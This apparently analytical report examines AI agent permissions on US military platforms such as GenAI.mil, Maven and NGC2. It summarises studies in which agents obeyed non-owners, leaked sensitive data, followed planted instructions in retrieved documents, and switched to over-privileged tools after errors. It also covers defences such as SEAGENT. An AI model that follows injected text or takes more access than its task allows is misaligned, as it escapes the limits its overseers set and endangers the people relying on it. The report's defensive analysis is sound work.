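A simple test for any link between two agents is to imagine them as one agent with both sets of permissions. If the brigade would have refused to create that agent, it should not let the two exchange free text. The test is strict enough to forbid some useful links. It is easier to pass when both agents work for one officer who may read the reports and move the fuel, because their combined permissions are then no greater than the officer's, though the enemy's false report could still mislead them.

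Some experimental evidence suggests that agents affect each other badly. Defense One describes a March 2026 study in which researchers from Harvard, MIT and elsewhere ran agents based on the models Claude and Kimi in a program called OpenClaw. The agents obeyed people who were not their owners, disclosed sensitive information and passed unsafe practices on to one another. OpenClaw is not a military platform, and a military platform that checked every request against a user's permissions would have prevented some of this behavior. Such checks would do less to stop unsafe practices from spreading through ordinary messages.

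### Whether anyone can govern them all

Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* reports that a defence intelligence security official was enthusiastic about letting people build their own agents, but conceded that tracking how each one performs is a major challenge and that governing all of them will be nearly impossible. The official was interviewed when the Pentagon announced Agent Network but was not part of that programme.

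Programme officials have answered this only indirectly. For Agent Network, they point to the promised testing and to commanders' control. Each pace-setting project also has one accountable leader, and senior officials review its results every month, according to Potomac Officers Club's *Agent Network*. For GenAI.mil, the official who spoke to Breaking Defense said the Impact Level 5 authorisation rests on a framework with "clear operational boundaries". Robert Malpass, a deputy head of the CDAO, praised the team that tests AI workflows and added that he was "on team 'Go Fast.'"

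The officials' best argument is that nobody has to inspect every agent if the platform limits them all at once. An agent on GenAI.mil cannot read a secret threat report kept on another network, however carelessly someone built the agent. At ten minutes per agent, a team of nine could inspect all 103,000 in about a year, but by then staff would have changed many of them and built several times as many new ones. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* (2026) quotes Jacob Glassman, a senior research official, who said that staff were under pressure to use the tools and were "innovating on their own."

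The security official's pessimism is easier to defend for combinations of agents. Those 103,000 agents would form about 5.3 billion pairs, far too many for anyone to review. It isn't known whether agents on GenAI.mil can message one another, and if they can't, most of those pairs are harmless. But a person can still copy one agent's answer into another, and neither agent's settings would show the connection.

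A platform-wide limit on data access also protects less as the data it allows becomes more sensitive. In July 2026 Cameron Stanley said that the Pentagon planned to offer GenAI.mil's models at higher classification levels (Edwards). If Agent Designer were offered there too, a sergeant could build an agent in an afternoon on a network that holds threat reports. The platform-wide limit would no longer keep those reports from the agent, so somebody would have to decide whether that agent needed them.

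## Whether agents get and use more access than they need

Whether the sergeant's agent needs the threat reports is a question of least privilege, the principle that a person or program should have only the access its task requires. If an agent that drafts leave forms can also reroute fuel, an administrator can remove the permission to reroute fuel because the agent doesn't need it. A fuel assistant does need that permission, even if it misuses it by sending a tanker down a mined road. Removing the permission would leave the officer without a fuel assistant, so the particular request has to be checked instead.

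Unneeded permissions are very common in ordinary computing. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites one vendor's analysis in which cloud accounts used only 1% of the permissions they held, and a study of 447,000 automated workflows on the code-hosting site GitHub, 99.8% of which had more access than they needed. Agents are also given permissions they don't need. For example, a coding assistant needs two read-only tools to summarise the open issues in one repository. If the programmer using it signed in with one of GitHub's older, broad access tokens, the assistant has about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository the programmer can open.

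People mostly leave their spare permissions alone, which is one reason the excess goes unnoticed for years. Agents may be different.

### An experiment on tool choice

*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) introduces ToolPrivBench, a test with 544 invented tasks in eight fields, including databases, healthcare and government services. Each task gives the agent six tools, any of which can do the whole job. Three are ordinary, and three have more power than the job needs, for example because they use administrator rights or skip an approval step. In one task, the agent has to record an employee's new manager. An ordinary tool sends the change through the personnel system, which checks and logs it, while a more powerful tool writes directly to the employee database.

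The first call to each ordinary tool fails with a temporary error, such as a lost connection. The agent has five turns to retry, switch tools or stop. Yang and colleagues counted a run as over-privileged if the agent used a powerful tool before trying every ordinary one.

The brigade officer might ask the assistant to mark a shipment as delayed. The narrow "Mark as delayed" action returns a connection error, so the model requests the older "Edit shipment" action, which can change any field. The record ends up correct, and nobody notices the switch. But "Edit shipment" also lets the model enter the wrong depot, a mistake it couldn't have made with "Mark as delayed," which has no depot field.

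Six of the 11 models made an over-privileged choice in more than 30% of tasks. Qwen3-8B, a small model that anyone can download, had the highest rate, at 64.9%. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. Even the better models chose powerful tools much more often after errors. GPT-5.2 started with a powerful tool in 5 tasks, turned to one after trying one ordinary tool in 13, and did so after trying two in 35.

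Teaching a model to refuse harmful requests doesn't reliably stop it from choosing tools with more access than it needs. After such training, a small Qwen model's score on a test of harmful behaviour fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. A task such as recording a new manager is harmless, so the model has no reason to refuse it. Training aimed at tool choice worked better, and lowered Qwen3-8B's rate of over-privileged choices to 27.0%.

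The exact rates are less reliable than the overall pattern. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) ran the same tasks on eight models in October for *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* Their figures for Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5 were close to the originals, but their rate for Llama-3.1-8B was 12.9%, compared with 55.9% originally. Only three of their eight models, all from the Qwen family, exceeded 30%.

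The rerun also showed that the original measure misses some over-privileged tool use. It doesn't count an agent that tries each ordinary tool once and then uses a powerful one, even though retrying any ordinary tool would have worked. Including these cases changes the results a great deal.

| Model | Powerful tool before trying every ordinary one | Powerful tool at any point |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4% | 77.2% |
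| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 18.6% | 62.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18.0% | 87.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7% | 16.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5% | 7.9% |

The extra cases were arguably not all mistakes. A clerk who had tried three normal routes and got three errors might also turn to a more powerful tool, and the model had no information showing that a retry would succeed. A careful clerk would ask first, though, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 came closest to this. In most tasks it tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the failure, often adding that it had deliberately not used the powerful tools. As a result, it finished only 19.9% of the tasks. That is acceptable when the task involves a personnel record, but it might not be to an officer whose battalion is about to run out of supplies.

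### Rules in the prompt and rules in the software

The easiest response is to add a sentence to the prompt telling the model to use the least powerful tool that can do the task. In the rerun, such an instruction cut Qwen3.5-397B's rate of early over-privileged choices from 38.4% to 9.9%. Also labeling each tool's description with a score for the tool's power cut the rate to 2.9%. But even with both, the model used a powerful tool at some point in 39.3% of tasks. On most models, labels alone mainly changed the order in which the agent tried its tools.

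Parkinson and colleagues also added an irrelevant note to each description, giving the tool's typical response time. DeepSeek-v3.2's rate rose from 18.6% to 30.7%. A builder who edits tool descriptions for an unrelated reason could therefore make a safety instruction less effective without changing its wording.

A rule in the prompt is more text for the model to take into account, alongside the task and the error messages, so it can't guarantee that the model won't use a tool. An enforced rule runs in a separate program, which checks each request against a list of permissions and gives the same result whatever the model has read. If an administrator removes the assistant's permission to use "Edit shipment", the assistant can't use it in any task.

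However, enforcement can't make the model choose well among the tools it still has. If some tasks require "Edit shipment", the platform will usually allow it for the other tasks too, so a prompt instruction about when to use it is worth having. But that instruction shouldn't be the only safeguard against the model changing the brigade's fuel shipments when a driver has only asked a question.

### Documents that contain instructions

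Prompt rules are even weaker when the model reads documents written by outsiders. The model receives retrieved material in the same text as the builder's instructions, so it may mistake a sentence in a document for an instruction and follow it, even if the document's author has no account on the platform.

Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, tested an agent with no protection on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in banking, travel and office work. The agent carried out the planted instructions in 39.1% of cases.

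For this reason, a builder should choose an assistant's sources and tools together. An assistant that reads contractors' emails but can only display text will at worst give a bad answer. Outsiders have little opportunity to influence one that reroutes fuel but reads only the brigade's own depot records. If someone later gives that second assistant access to the emails, a contractor may be able to influence where the tankers go. Permission to read email looks harmless by itself, as does permission to reroute fuel when the user is a logistics officer, so the builder should review the tools whenever the sources change.

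### Systems that check each request

Ji and colleagues designed a system called SEAGENT around this connection between sources and tools. Before anyone uses the agent, somebody labels each document store as vetted or unvetted and each tool by how serious its effects are. While the agent works, SEAGENT keeps a graph of which information has passed to which agent. When the agent requests a tool, SEAGENT looks for a forbidden path that leads to it. For a document store d and a tool t, one of its rules is to refuse the request if

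there is a path from d to t, d is unvetted, and the sensitivity of t is above low.

Suppose the fuel assistant retrieves a contractor's note and then requests "Reroute shipment". SEAGENT blocks the request because the store of notes is unvetted and rerouting is serious. It would do so even if the note contained only a phone number, because the rule depends on the path, not the content. This prevents clever wording from getting past the rule, but it also blocks plenty of legitimate work. Administrators can write rules that prompt the user instead of blocking the request. If no rule matches, the request goes ahead.

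In IsolateGPT, an earlier system that Ji and colleagues used for comparison, one language model reads the user's request and writes a plan. Separate models, each confined to one tool, carry out the steps. The system flags any request outside the plan. If the plan for the fuel question were to search the depots and then reroute a shipment, IsolateGPT would flag an attempt to send an email.

Where the table gives three figures, they are for tasks that need one tool, two tools, and three or more.

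| Measure | No protection | IsolateGPT | SEAGENT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted instructions carried out on AgentDojo | 39.1% | 0.8% | 0% |
| The same, for instructions in retrieved documents on another benchmark | 50–80% | 43–55% if the planning model read them, 3–6% otherwise | 0% |
| False alarms on harmless tasks | Not applicable | 5.3%, 18.3%, 5.9% | 0%, 0%, 5.1% |
| Correct tool calls | 70%, 79%, 63% | 54%, 37%, 37% | 75%, 71%, 68% |
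| Seconds per task | 11, 10, 16 | 22, 34, 64 | 9, 11, 13 |

IsolateGPT did badly when the planted text reached the model that writes the plan. A check that relies on a language model can fail in the same way as the agent it checks. SEAGENT applies its rules with ordinary software, and each check took less than a hundredth of a second.

SEAGENT's times in the table come from runs without its memory component, which controls what an agent may carry over from earlier exchanges. With the component on, short tasks used about a third more tokens and took 3 to 6 seconds instead of about 2, and average correctness was 68.3%, compared with 73.0% for the unprotected agent. In longer conversations between several agents, the component reduced token use.

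The zeros call for caution because Ji and colleagues wrote the rules and checked the labels themselves, knowing what kinds of attack the benchmarks contained. They also ran the tests of IsolateGPT. Their result shows that correct labels and suitable rules stop these attacks, but not how often a busy administrator would label a source wrongly.

They also assume that agents overreach only when someone misleads them, but Yang and colleagues' results contradict this. If "Mark as delayed" times out and the model uses "Edit shipment" instead, the graph may contain no unvetted document, in which case SEAGENT would find no matching rule and allow the request.

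SEAGENT's false-alarm rate is probably the figure least likely to hold in a headquarters. It raised only two false alarms in these tests, both when an agent looked something up on Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or book an appointment. Agents in the benchmark rarely read an unvetted source and then acted, but that is most of an operations officer's job, which includes moving tankers in response to reports from informants, drivers and allied units. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted to prevent the alarms, but a brigade can't label its informants as trusted for that reason alone.

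### The Army's memo on NGC2

Labels and rules are useful only if the platform enforces them. In September 2025 the US Army found that one of its platforms, Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), was enforcing very little. NGC2 connects soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders, and Anduril had a $100 million contract to build a prototype with Palantir, Microsoft and several smaller companies. On 5 September Gabriele Chiulli, chief technology officer in the office of the Army's chief information officer, signed an internal memo about NGC2, which Breaking Defense obtained.

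Any authorised user of the early NGC2 prototype, the Army's battlefield communication system from Anduril and Palantir, could open every application and all the data, whatever their clearance or job, and the system kept no log of what they did, according to a Reuters report in BNN Bloomberg, *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025). The report quotes Chiulli as writing, "We cannot control who sees what, we cannot see what users are doing." The system also ran other companies' applications that the Army had not assessed. One had 25 serious flaws in its code, and three others each had over 200 vulnerabilities that still needed examining. Chiulli concluded that an enemy could probably gain lasting, undetected access and that the Army should treat the system as "very high risk". Pomerleau's *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies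 in early NGC2 prototype* quotes a further complaint about "a rush to get capabilities into the system without actual oversight".

The published findings concern people's access, not language models' access. Integrators commonly assure customers that an assistant can read only what its user may read. On this prototype, that assurance would have been accurate but would not have restricted the assistant, because every user could read everything. Without logs, nobody could have worked out afterwards what an assistant had opened.

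Leonel Garciga, then the Army's chief information officer, replied that the memo was part of a process for finding and mitigating vulnerabilities. *Army Discovers, Immediately Resolves NGC2 Cybersecurity Risks* (Collins, 2025) quotes him as saying that the process had let the Army "quickly identify and assist" those who had to fix them. Anduril called the memo "an outdated snapshot", and Palantir said no vulnerabilities had been found in its platform.

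These replies and the memo could both be true. Palantir's software could have no flaws even if someone had given every user of the wider system the same access, or if another company's application in that system had many security flaws. Palantir's statement is about the quality of its code and doesn't explain why anyone could see everything.

Accounts of the fixes are mostly second-hand. Particle.news' *Army Memo Calls NGC2 Prototype ‘Very High Risk’* reports that Garciga said the Army resolved most problems within days or weeks, with one application still needing work. dev.ua's *US Army finds critical cyber threats in Anduril and Palantir's NGC2* reports that an exercise called Ivy Sting went ahead on 15 September, ten days after the memo.

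The later evidence is better for applications than for data access. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) reports that by August 2026 every application had to pass code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before use, and that monitoring tools had automatically quarantined one that behaved oddly during testing. For data access, Lieutenant General Jeth Rey said the Army is implementing attribute-based access control, which decides each request from facts about the user and the data, according to GovCIO Media's *Army Leaders Emphasize Data Security as Foundation for NGC2*. That is the right kind of remedy for the memo's main complaint, but it was unfinished when Rey spoke, and no public test shows that soldiers now see only what their jobs require.

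NGC2 has meanwhile grown. In June 2026 Palantir announced that its Foundry would be the system's cloud data layer, with Anduril's Lattice as the layer for units in the field. *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that Anduril won a five-year Army contract in October, worth up to $1.8 billion, to extend NGC2 to more units, beginning with I Corps. *Army plans to work with OpenAI on Project Gatekeeper* (Harper, 2026) describes a new initiative to accredit vendors' software faster. Chiulli, who objected to the earlier rush, is now the Army's acting chief information officer and has to speed up approvals without causing another rush.

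### Whether platform permissions are enough

A defender of platform permissions could say that NGC2 only shows what happens without them. On a properly configured platform, all of an agent's access passes through the platform, its grants match its tasks, and its permitted steps are harmless even in combination. If all of that were true, it wouldn't much matter which tools the model tended to choose or what it had read.

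The claim that access passes through the platform is the easiest to make true, but doing so takes constant work. NGC2 combines more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors, and each is a possible way around the controls. The program that carries out an agent's tool requests may also hold credentials that give more access than any one request uses. In their proposal for elastic least privilege, Parkinson and colleagues treat such programs as potentially hostile and define the agent's authority to include everything it could cause through them. An administrator who reads only the permissions listed under the agent's name will often underestimate that authority.

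Grants that match tasks are harder to achieve, because an agent usually has more than one task. If the agent's tasks need the sets of permissions T₁, …, Tₙ, a fixed grant G has to contain all of them:

G ⊇ T₁ ∪ T₂ ∪ … ∪ Tₙ

While it works on task i, the agent also has G \ Tᵢ, the permissions that only other tasks need. If an assistant has ten actions, one for each of ten kinds of task, it has nine that its current task does not need. An administrator could remove every permission that no task needs, and the model would still have nine other actions to try when its first choice returns an error.

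Splitting the assistant into ten agents would reduce the excess but annoy its users. Parkinson and colleagues would instead lend permissions. An agent would start with very few and borrow others for a limited time, within bounds set by its owner. Each loan would use up part of a budget that refills. The idea of budgeting access is older and came from national security. In 2004 JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, proposed tokens that would represent the risk of giving someone access to a secret document. Parkinson and colleagues' proposal is explicitly a research agenda, and nobody has yet shown that lending works well for agents. If the budget is too small, an overnight agent could also use it up by midnight and then be unable to hold a tanker.

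The assumption that permitted steps are harmless together is the weakest. A confused deputy or a pair of linked agents can do damage without a single forbidden step. The proposal therefore adopts a rule from Meta under which an agent may not combine three things in one session: untrusted input, sensitive data, and a way to send information out or change something. Borrowing gets more expensive as the session approaches that combination. If φ is the fraction of the three that the session already has, the platform multiplies the price of further permissions by

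s = 1 / (1 − φ).

Suppose the fuel assistant reads an untrusted note from a contractor. Then φ = 1/3 and the multiplier is 1.5. It next reads a sensitive threat report, and the multiplier rises to 3. If it then asks to message the drivers, the platform refuses outright. Unlike a read filter, the platform takes into account what the assistant has already read. It refuses even if the permission to read threat reports has since expired, because the report is still in the text the model receives.

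But the rule would also forbid the most useful version of the fuel assistant, which can read outside messages, access mine locations and move the tankers. The brigade would have to split the work between sessions and have an officer pass the conclusion from one to the other. Some commanders will decide that the delay is more dangerous than the risk the rule reduces, and in some battles they may be right.

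Permissions limit the damage an agent can do. An administrator should set them on the assumption that the agent will sometimes use all the access it has, at a bad moment and for a poor reason. The decision to grant "Edit shipment", for example, should depend less on how convenient it is in routine use than on whether the brigade could cope if the assistant misused it at 02:00 during a network failure.

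### From office tasks to a headquarters

ToolPrivBench covers eight fields, none of them military, and its tools are simulated. Every task comes with six interchangeable tools, which a well-maintained platform shouldn't have. The models tested are older than those Palantir now offers to the US government, and newer models may well do better, since the strongest models tested did best. The percentages therefore aren't reliable forecasts for Maven or NGC2.

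The underlying behaviour seems more likely to carry over. In the rerun, the average rate of early over-privileged choices ranged only from 24% to 32% across the eight fields, so the behaviour doesn't seem specific to one subject. Tool errors affect the rate more than the subject does. Parkinson and colleagues tested two Qwen models with tools that all worked the first time, and the models used a powerful tool in only 8.1% and 6.1% of tasks. When the ordinary tools failed at first, the models' early over-privileged rates were 56.6% and 63.4%.

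Errors are common in field headquarters. Axios reported that some soldiers at the Army's exercise at Fort Irwin in the summer of 2026 temporarily lost access to parts of NGC2 because of connection problems, even though no real enemy was trying to cut them off. An agent in a field headquarters could face failed tools far more often than one in an office.

The results for SEAGENT may overstate how well it would work in a war, because its benchmarks contain a fixed set of planted instructions. A hostile intelligence service would keep changing its approach and look for sources wrongly labelled as vetted. However, armies already label data by sensitivity and keep it on separate networks, so they start with more of the necessary infrastructure than most companies.

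An army could replace much of this guesswork with a trial on its own tools. It could copy the brigade's assistant into a test system, make the narrow actions fail at random, and count how often the model then uses a broader one and how often the checks block legitimate work. The trial would be inexpensive, since the 13,600 runs on hosted models in the October study cost about $118.

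## Who sets the permissions

No single person sets all of an assistant's permissions. The powers to make a model available, release data, build tools and approve the whole system are separate, and different people usually hold them. If the brigade finds that its fuel assistant can open reports about informants, it may therefore have trouble working out who allowed this.

| Decision | Role | In the brigade (invented) |
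|---|---|---|
| Which models the platform can offer | Integrator's engineer | Makes a Gemini model available on the brigade's network |
| Which of those models to switch on, and for whom | Platform administrator | Switches Gemini on for the logistics staff |
| Who may read the data | Data owner | The intelligence section decides who holds the Intelligence marking |
| What an assistant can query and do | Application builder | A sergeant adds shipments, depots and the "Reroute shipment" action |
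| Whether the system may run at all | Authorising official | A senior official accepts the risk of running it on the secret network |

In a small headquarters, one person may hold several of these roles. If the sergeant also administered the platform, the assistant might begin moving fuel without anyone else having checked the choice of model.

### Making a model available

Palantir calls each customer's installation an enrollment, and its enrollment administrators control which models the customer's staff can use. Palantir shows them every model family in one of three states:

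- **Enabled:** users and builders can use the family now.
- **Disabled:** the family is available, but no administrator has activated it. An administrator can do so by accepting the terms and conditions.
- **Disallowed:** a legal, geographical or infrastructure constraint rules the family out. Palantir Support has to configure it manually before anyone can use it.

An administrator can enable a model family for only some of the organisations in an enrollment. If an American and a Canadian brigade shared an enrollment, the administrator could enable Gemini for the Americans alone. The administrator can also restrict AIP as a whole to chosen organisations or groups of users. On a project that belongs to both brigades, AIP works only if it is enabled for both, so leaving it off for the Canadians would stop the Americans from using it there too.

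Once an administrator has accepted a provider's terms and enabled it, Palantir may enable further model families from that provider if they meet the "eligibility requirements" under the same terms. Suppose the brigade tests one Gemini family and accepts Google's terms to use it. Palantir could later enable a second family, and a builder could choose it for the fuel assistant before anyone in the brigade had tested it. Models from a new provider still need a separate acceptance.

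This rule is probably recent. A version of the same Palantir page that lacks the marking policy introduced in October 2026 tells administrators to accept terms for each model family. Under that version, an administrator who did nothing got no new models, but now they may get several and have to review the list and disable any the brigade doesn't want. Disabling a family breaks every workflow that relies on it, so this gets harder the longer the administrator waits.

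Customers can also register their own models. According to Palantir, only an enrollment administrator with editing rights on the connection to the model can do this. Users don't need permission on that connection afterwards. Palantir recommends registering a model only when the customer can't use Palantir's models for legal or compliance reasons, or has a special model of its own.

Sometimes officials far above the administrator make the decision. In September 2026, Vincent reported that the Pentagon was about to move all classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October. An administrator on a classified network probably could not have kept Claude, even if the local fuel assistant worked well with it.

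### Releasing data

Markings let data owners keep control of their data after other people start using it. In one arrangement Palantir describes, each data owner has a marking and decides who receives it. If an operations officer builds a new table from the intelligence section's reports, the table inherits that section's marking, and the officer has to ask the section before a colleague without the marking can open the table.

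Palantir divides control of a marking into four permissions: managing it, applying it, removing it from files, and being a member, which lets a person see the data it protects. A clerk could therefore label threat reports without being able to read them. A manager, however, controls the list of members and could presumably add their own name. Whoever creates a marking automatically becomes a manager. Palantir advises giving the permissions to different people.

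By default, both the Data Governance Officer and the Organization Administrator can manage the categories that markings belong to, according to a reply in the Palantir forum thread *What is the role for creating marking groups?* A customer that wants only one person to have this power has to create custom roles. Moving a file to another organisation requires a separate permission, "Expand access", which an administrator has to grant on the organisation the file is leaving (Palantir's *Manage organizations and spaces*).

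Palantir says the administrators of an enrollment and those of an organisation inside it have strictly independent powers. The enrollment's administrators decide which markings a language model may receive, while the data owner decides which people hold them. The intelligence section could therefore choose ten people to read its reports but have no say in whether those ten can pass the reports to a model. A careful brigade would require its staff to get the section's agreement before changing the model policy, but Palantir doesn't describe the software as enforcing such a rule.

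### Building the assistant

The builder works within limits that administrators and data owners set. Palantir's *Getting started* describes how a builder chooses one of the enabled models, writes instructions, adds retrieval sources and tools, tests the chatbot and publishes it. None of these steps requires a second person's approval. Users still need their own access to the model and the data.

Builders may have more power over actions than their commanders realise. According to Palantir's guide to its Workshop application, only an administrators' group can define actions, but Palantir's *Ontology permissions* describes a newer arrangement in which a person's role in a project determines what they can edit. To change an action, a person needs editing rights on it and on every type of record it edits. New Ontologies use this arrangement, while the owner of an older one has to switch it on.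 If the brigade gives the sergeant an Editor role to add a property to the shipment records, that role could also let the sergeant loosen the criteria on "Reroute shipment".

According to Palantir, anyone who can set up an action can also attach notifications to it. Calls to outside systems are off by default, and adding them requires further permissions.

### What only the integrator can do

Some steps require Palantir's staff even if the customer has appointed every administrator it needs. Palantir has to release disallowed models. Palantir's *Managing access* adds that some beta or limited-release settings stay locked until the customer contacts Palantir Support.

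For a military customer, the most important of these steps is setting up classification markings. Palantir says it must be involved in the configuration and can also set rules for which combinations of markings are valid. For example, the American label NOFORN bars release to foreigners, so it contradicts a label that makes a report releasable to Canada. An engineer could make the platform reject that combination, but if the engineer forgot, an analyst could attach both labels by mistake. Whether a Canadian could then open the report would depend on how the engineer had set up the two categories. The military decides what its labels mean, but the engineer has to implement them correctly in the software.

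Palantir also makes choices before customers use its platform. Palantir says it obtains technical and contractual guarantees from a model's provider before offering the model, and it leaves destructive tools out of Palantir MCP, its product for connecting outside coding assistants (Palantir). These choices are documented for the commercial product, but Palantir's choices for Maven mostly have to be inferred.

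| Decision | Documented for the commercial product | Not public for Maven |
|---|---|---|
| Offering a model | Law, geography or infrastructure can rule it out | Why a particular model is missing from a network |
| Adding models under accepted terms | Palantir may do this for eligible families | What makes a family eligible, and whether this happens on classified networks |
| Classification markings | Palantir configures them and can restrict combinations | Which categories and combinations it configured |
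| Default settings | AIP is on in new enrollments, while calls to outside systems are off | Whether the military version starts with the same settings |
| Administering the enrollment | The customer's administrators control the models | Whether soldiers, civil servants or Palantir employees hold the role |

The most important of these gaps is who administers Maven. A Marine Corps message describes Maven as government-owned and contractor-operated, which suggests that Palantir's employees do some of the daily administration. But "operated" could mean that they only keep the servers running while officers make every decision about access. Palantir's public list of models, *Supported LLMs*, says that availability differs between enrollments, so an outsider can't use it to work out which models Maven offers.

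### American rules on secret data

Someone must still decide who should hold a correctly configured marking. The main text on classified information in the United States is Executive Order 13526, signed in 2009. According to The IT Law Wiki's summary, a person generally needs an official finding of eligibility, a signed non-disclosure agreement and a need to know to see classified information. The order defines need to know as requiring specific information to carry out an authorised government function. A logistics officer with a Top Secret clearance therefore has no right to browse every Top Secret file.

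The agency that produced the information can add limits. Under the order, another agency that receives it may normally pass it on to people who meet the three conditions. But if the originating agency has marked the information as needing prior permission, the receiving agency must get that permission first. Intelligence agencies label such information ORCON, short for "originator controlled".

The order's need-to-know test concerns people, and it isn't obvious how to apply it to an agent. When an officer asks about the port road, the officer's need to know can determine what the assistant retrieves. But an agent that scans a whole feed overnight reads many reports that no one will ever need. The Pentagon has not published how it applies the test to such agents.

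The Department of War (2026), however, pressed for wider access to data in an AI strategy that Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 9 January. It was one of three coordinated memoranda issued that day, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). The strategy gave every part of the department 30 days to deliver its current data catalogues, which list its data and how to access them at all classification levels, and ordered "parallel treatment" for intelligence data within the same period. It also authorised the CDAO, the Pentagon's AI office at the time, to direct the release of any of the department's data to "cleared users with valid purpose, consistent with security guidelines".

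The memo requires anyone who refuses a CDAO request for data to justify the refusal within seven days to the under secretary for research and engineering, who can overturn it or take it to the deputy secretary. It does not require anyone to justify releasing data. An official who is unsure whether an agent should have access to a data feed can therefore avoid a dispute with a senior leader by approving it. The under secretary who reviews refusals is also responsible for developing technology, while a different under secretary is responsible for intelligence and security.

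Suppose the brigade wants its assistant to read intercepted radio messages from the National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the department. If the NSA refused a request from the CDAO, the seven-day rule would apply. If the messages came from the CIA, which is outside the department, the memo would give the CDAO no obvious power to release them. In either case, the officers using the assistant would need clearance and a valid purpose. The memo doesn't say whether a "valid purpose" is the same as need to know, which applies to specific information. A purpose such as "planning fuel supply" could cover a whole feed.

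The memo also created a monthly Barrier Removal Board with authority to waive "non-statutory requirements". The board probably can't waive the President's rules on secrecy, even though they are in an executive order rather than a statute, because the U.S. Code's *Procedures* (2014) requires the President to set procedures for access to classified information that bind every department. The board's power more plausibly covers the Pentagon's own rules, which could include many of the reviews that slow a data request.

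### Approving the whole system

Even if the data owner agrees, the brigade can't run the assistant on a military network without an authorisation to operate (ATO), a senior official's formal decision to let a system run and accept the remaining risks. Classified networks are national security systems. In June 2026, President Trump signed a policy that made the NSA's director the national manager for these systems and re-established the committee that sets their security standards (Edwards (2026), in *Trump Releases National Security Systems Cybersecurity Policy*).

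The authorising official has the broadest power in the process but makes few of the detailed choices. An ATO covers the system and the way its owners propose to run it. The official could not practically approve each object type in each assistant, especially when builders can publish a new assistant in an afternoon. The official can set conditions, such as requiring a person to approve every action that moves fuel, but someone has to check that builders follow them.

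The January strategy directs the CDAO to speed up approvals through reciprocity, in which one part of the department accepts another's authorisation instead of repeating the work. This makes sense for software, because a flaw in Palantir's code would be the same flaw in any brigade. It makes less sense for permissions, because one brigade may have restricted its threat reports carefully while another running the same software may have opened them to everyone, as the Army found on its NGC2 prototype.

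The strategy also calls for the latest models to be in use within 30 days of their public release. That fits Palantir's rule on adding models under accepted terms, but it leaves little time to find out whether a new model uses the brigade's tools differently. Officials may also soon have more software to authorise. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* that the Pentagon's guidance on "Accelerated Mission Software", in effect since 8 September, sets procedures for developing software with AI's help.

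### Letting AI help with the labels

A wrong label on the data can expose a secret even if everyone involved does their job properly. The platform compares a person's authorisations with the label but doesn't check whether the label fits the contents. If an analyst marks the report about the informant Confidential when it should be Secret, the platform will show it to people with only Confidential clearance, and so will any assistant working for them.

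People still enter many of the labels by hand. Where classification markings are in use, Palantir requires the person who creates a dataset from scratch to set its classification, and any mistake carries over to tables built from it. File labels can also change when a customer moves an application between installations, because Palantir's Marketplace, which packages the application, does not carry over file classifications. Each file takes the classification of the project that receives it, though moving to a lower classification requires permission to declassify (Palantir).

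In October 2026 the Pentagon ordered a trial of AI for security classification. Lawrence (2026), in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*, reports that Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg's memo calls for the Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME), a set of AI tools developed by the Air Force, to be deployed on a small scale within six months. If the trial succeeds, ACME will become the Pentagon's "single, digital authoritative reference" for original classification decisions, which first make a kind of information secret. Specially designated officials have traditionally made these decisions, and other people then apply them to the documents they write.

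The present system performs poorly, so ACME has a low standard to beat. An Air Force notice from August describes hundreds of officials using outdated programs, with high error rates, frequent over-classification and a paper backlog of about 140 million pages. Josh Wallin, a defence researcher at the Center for a New American Security, told Lawrence that automation could help with both over- and under-classification, and that mistakes would matter little for most information. Wallin also warned that an AI system could make mistakes faster, that an enemy might obtain wrongly released information through an ally with weak security, and that someone could piece together a secret from declassified fragments.

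If ACME classified road closures too high, the fuel assistant would leave them out of its answers to drivers, whereas it might quote informants' reports that ACME had classified too low. An overall accuracy figure would not distinguish between these errors. If ACME labelled the whole backlog and set the classification too low on one page in a thousand, it would under-protect 140,000 pages. The Pentagon could make the trial much more informative by reporting each kind of error separately and comparing both with the errors that officials make now.

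An error in the central reference would also spread further than one analyst's error, because everyone relying on the reference would repeat it. The Pentagon did not immediately answer Lawrence's question about which AI models the trial would use. The Pentagon was rolling out the system by 24 November, according to Federal News Network's *DoD rolls out new system to improve classified information handling* (2026).

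### Broad or narrow access

Supporters of broad access argue mainly that the military needs to move quickly. "Our data advantage is meaningless if our developers and operators cannot exploit it," Hegseth wrote in the January strategy. He also wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", but offered no evidence. Air Force Secretary Troy Meink makes a similar case in the Department of the Air Force's *Data Strategy*, which tells leaders at every level to remove organisational barriers so that troops get trusted data when they need it for a mission.

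Vincent (2026) reports in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access across its enterprise* that the Pentagon is using Maven to bring scattered command systems into one shared picture. A source told Vincent that new licences would give the Marine Corps "unfettered access" to Maven's capabilities at the unclassified, secret and top-secret levels. But the official message offers Marines accounts only on networks they already have permission to use. According to Feinberg's memo, wrong classifications trap vital data in separate stores and slow innovation.

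This case is strong for the fuel assistant, which can't find 20,000 litres of diesel if it can't access the system that holds the depot records. An officer who has to phone three offices instead may get the answer after the battalion has run out.

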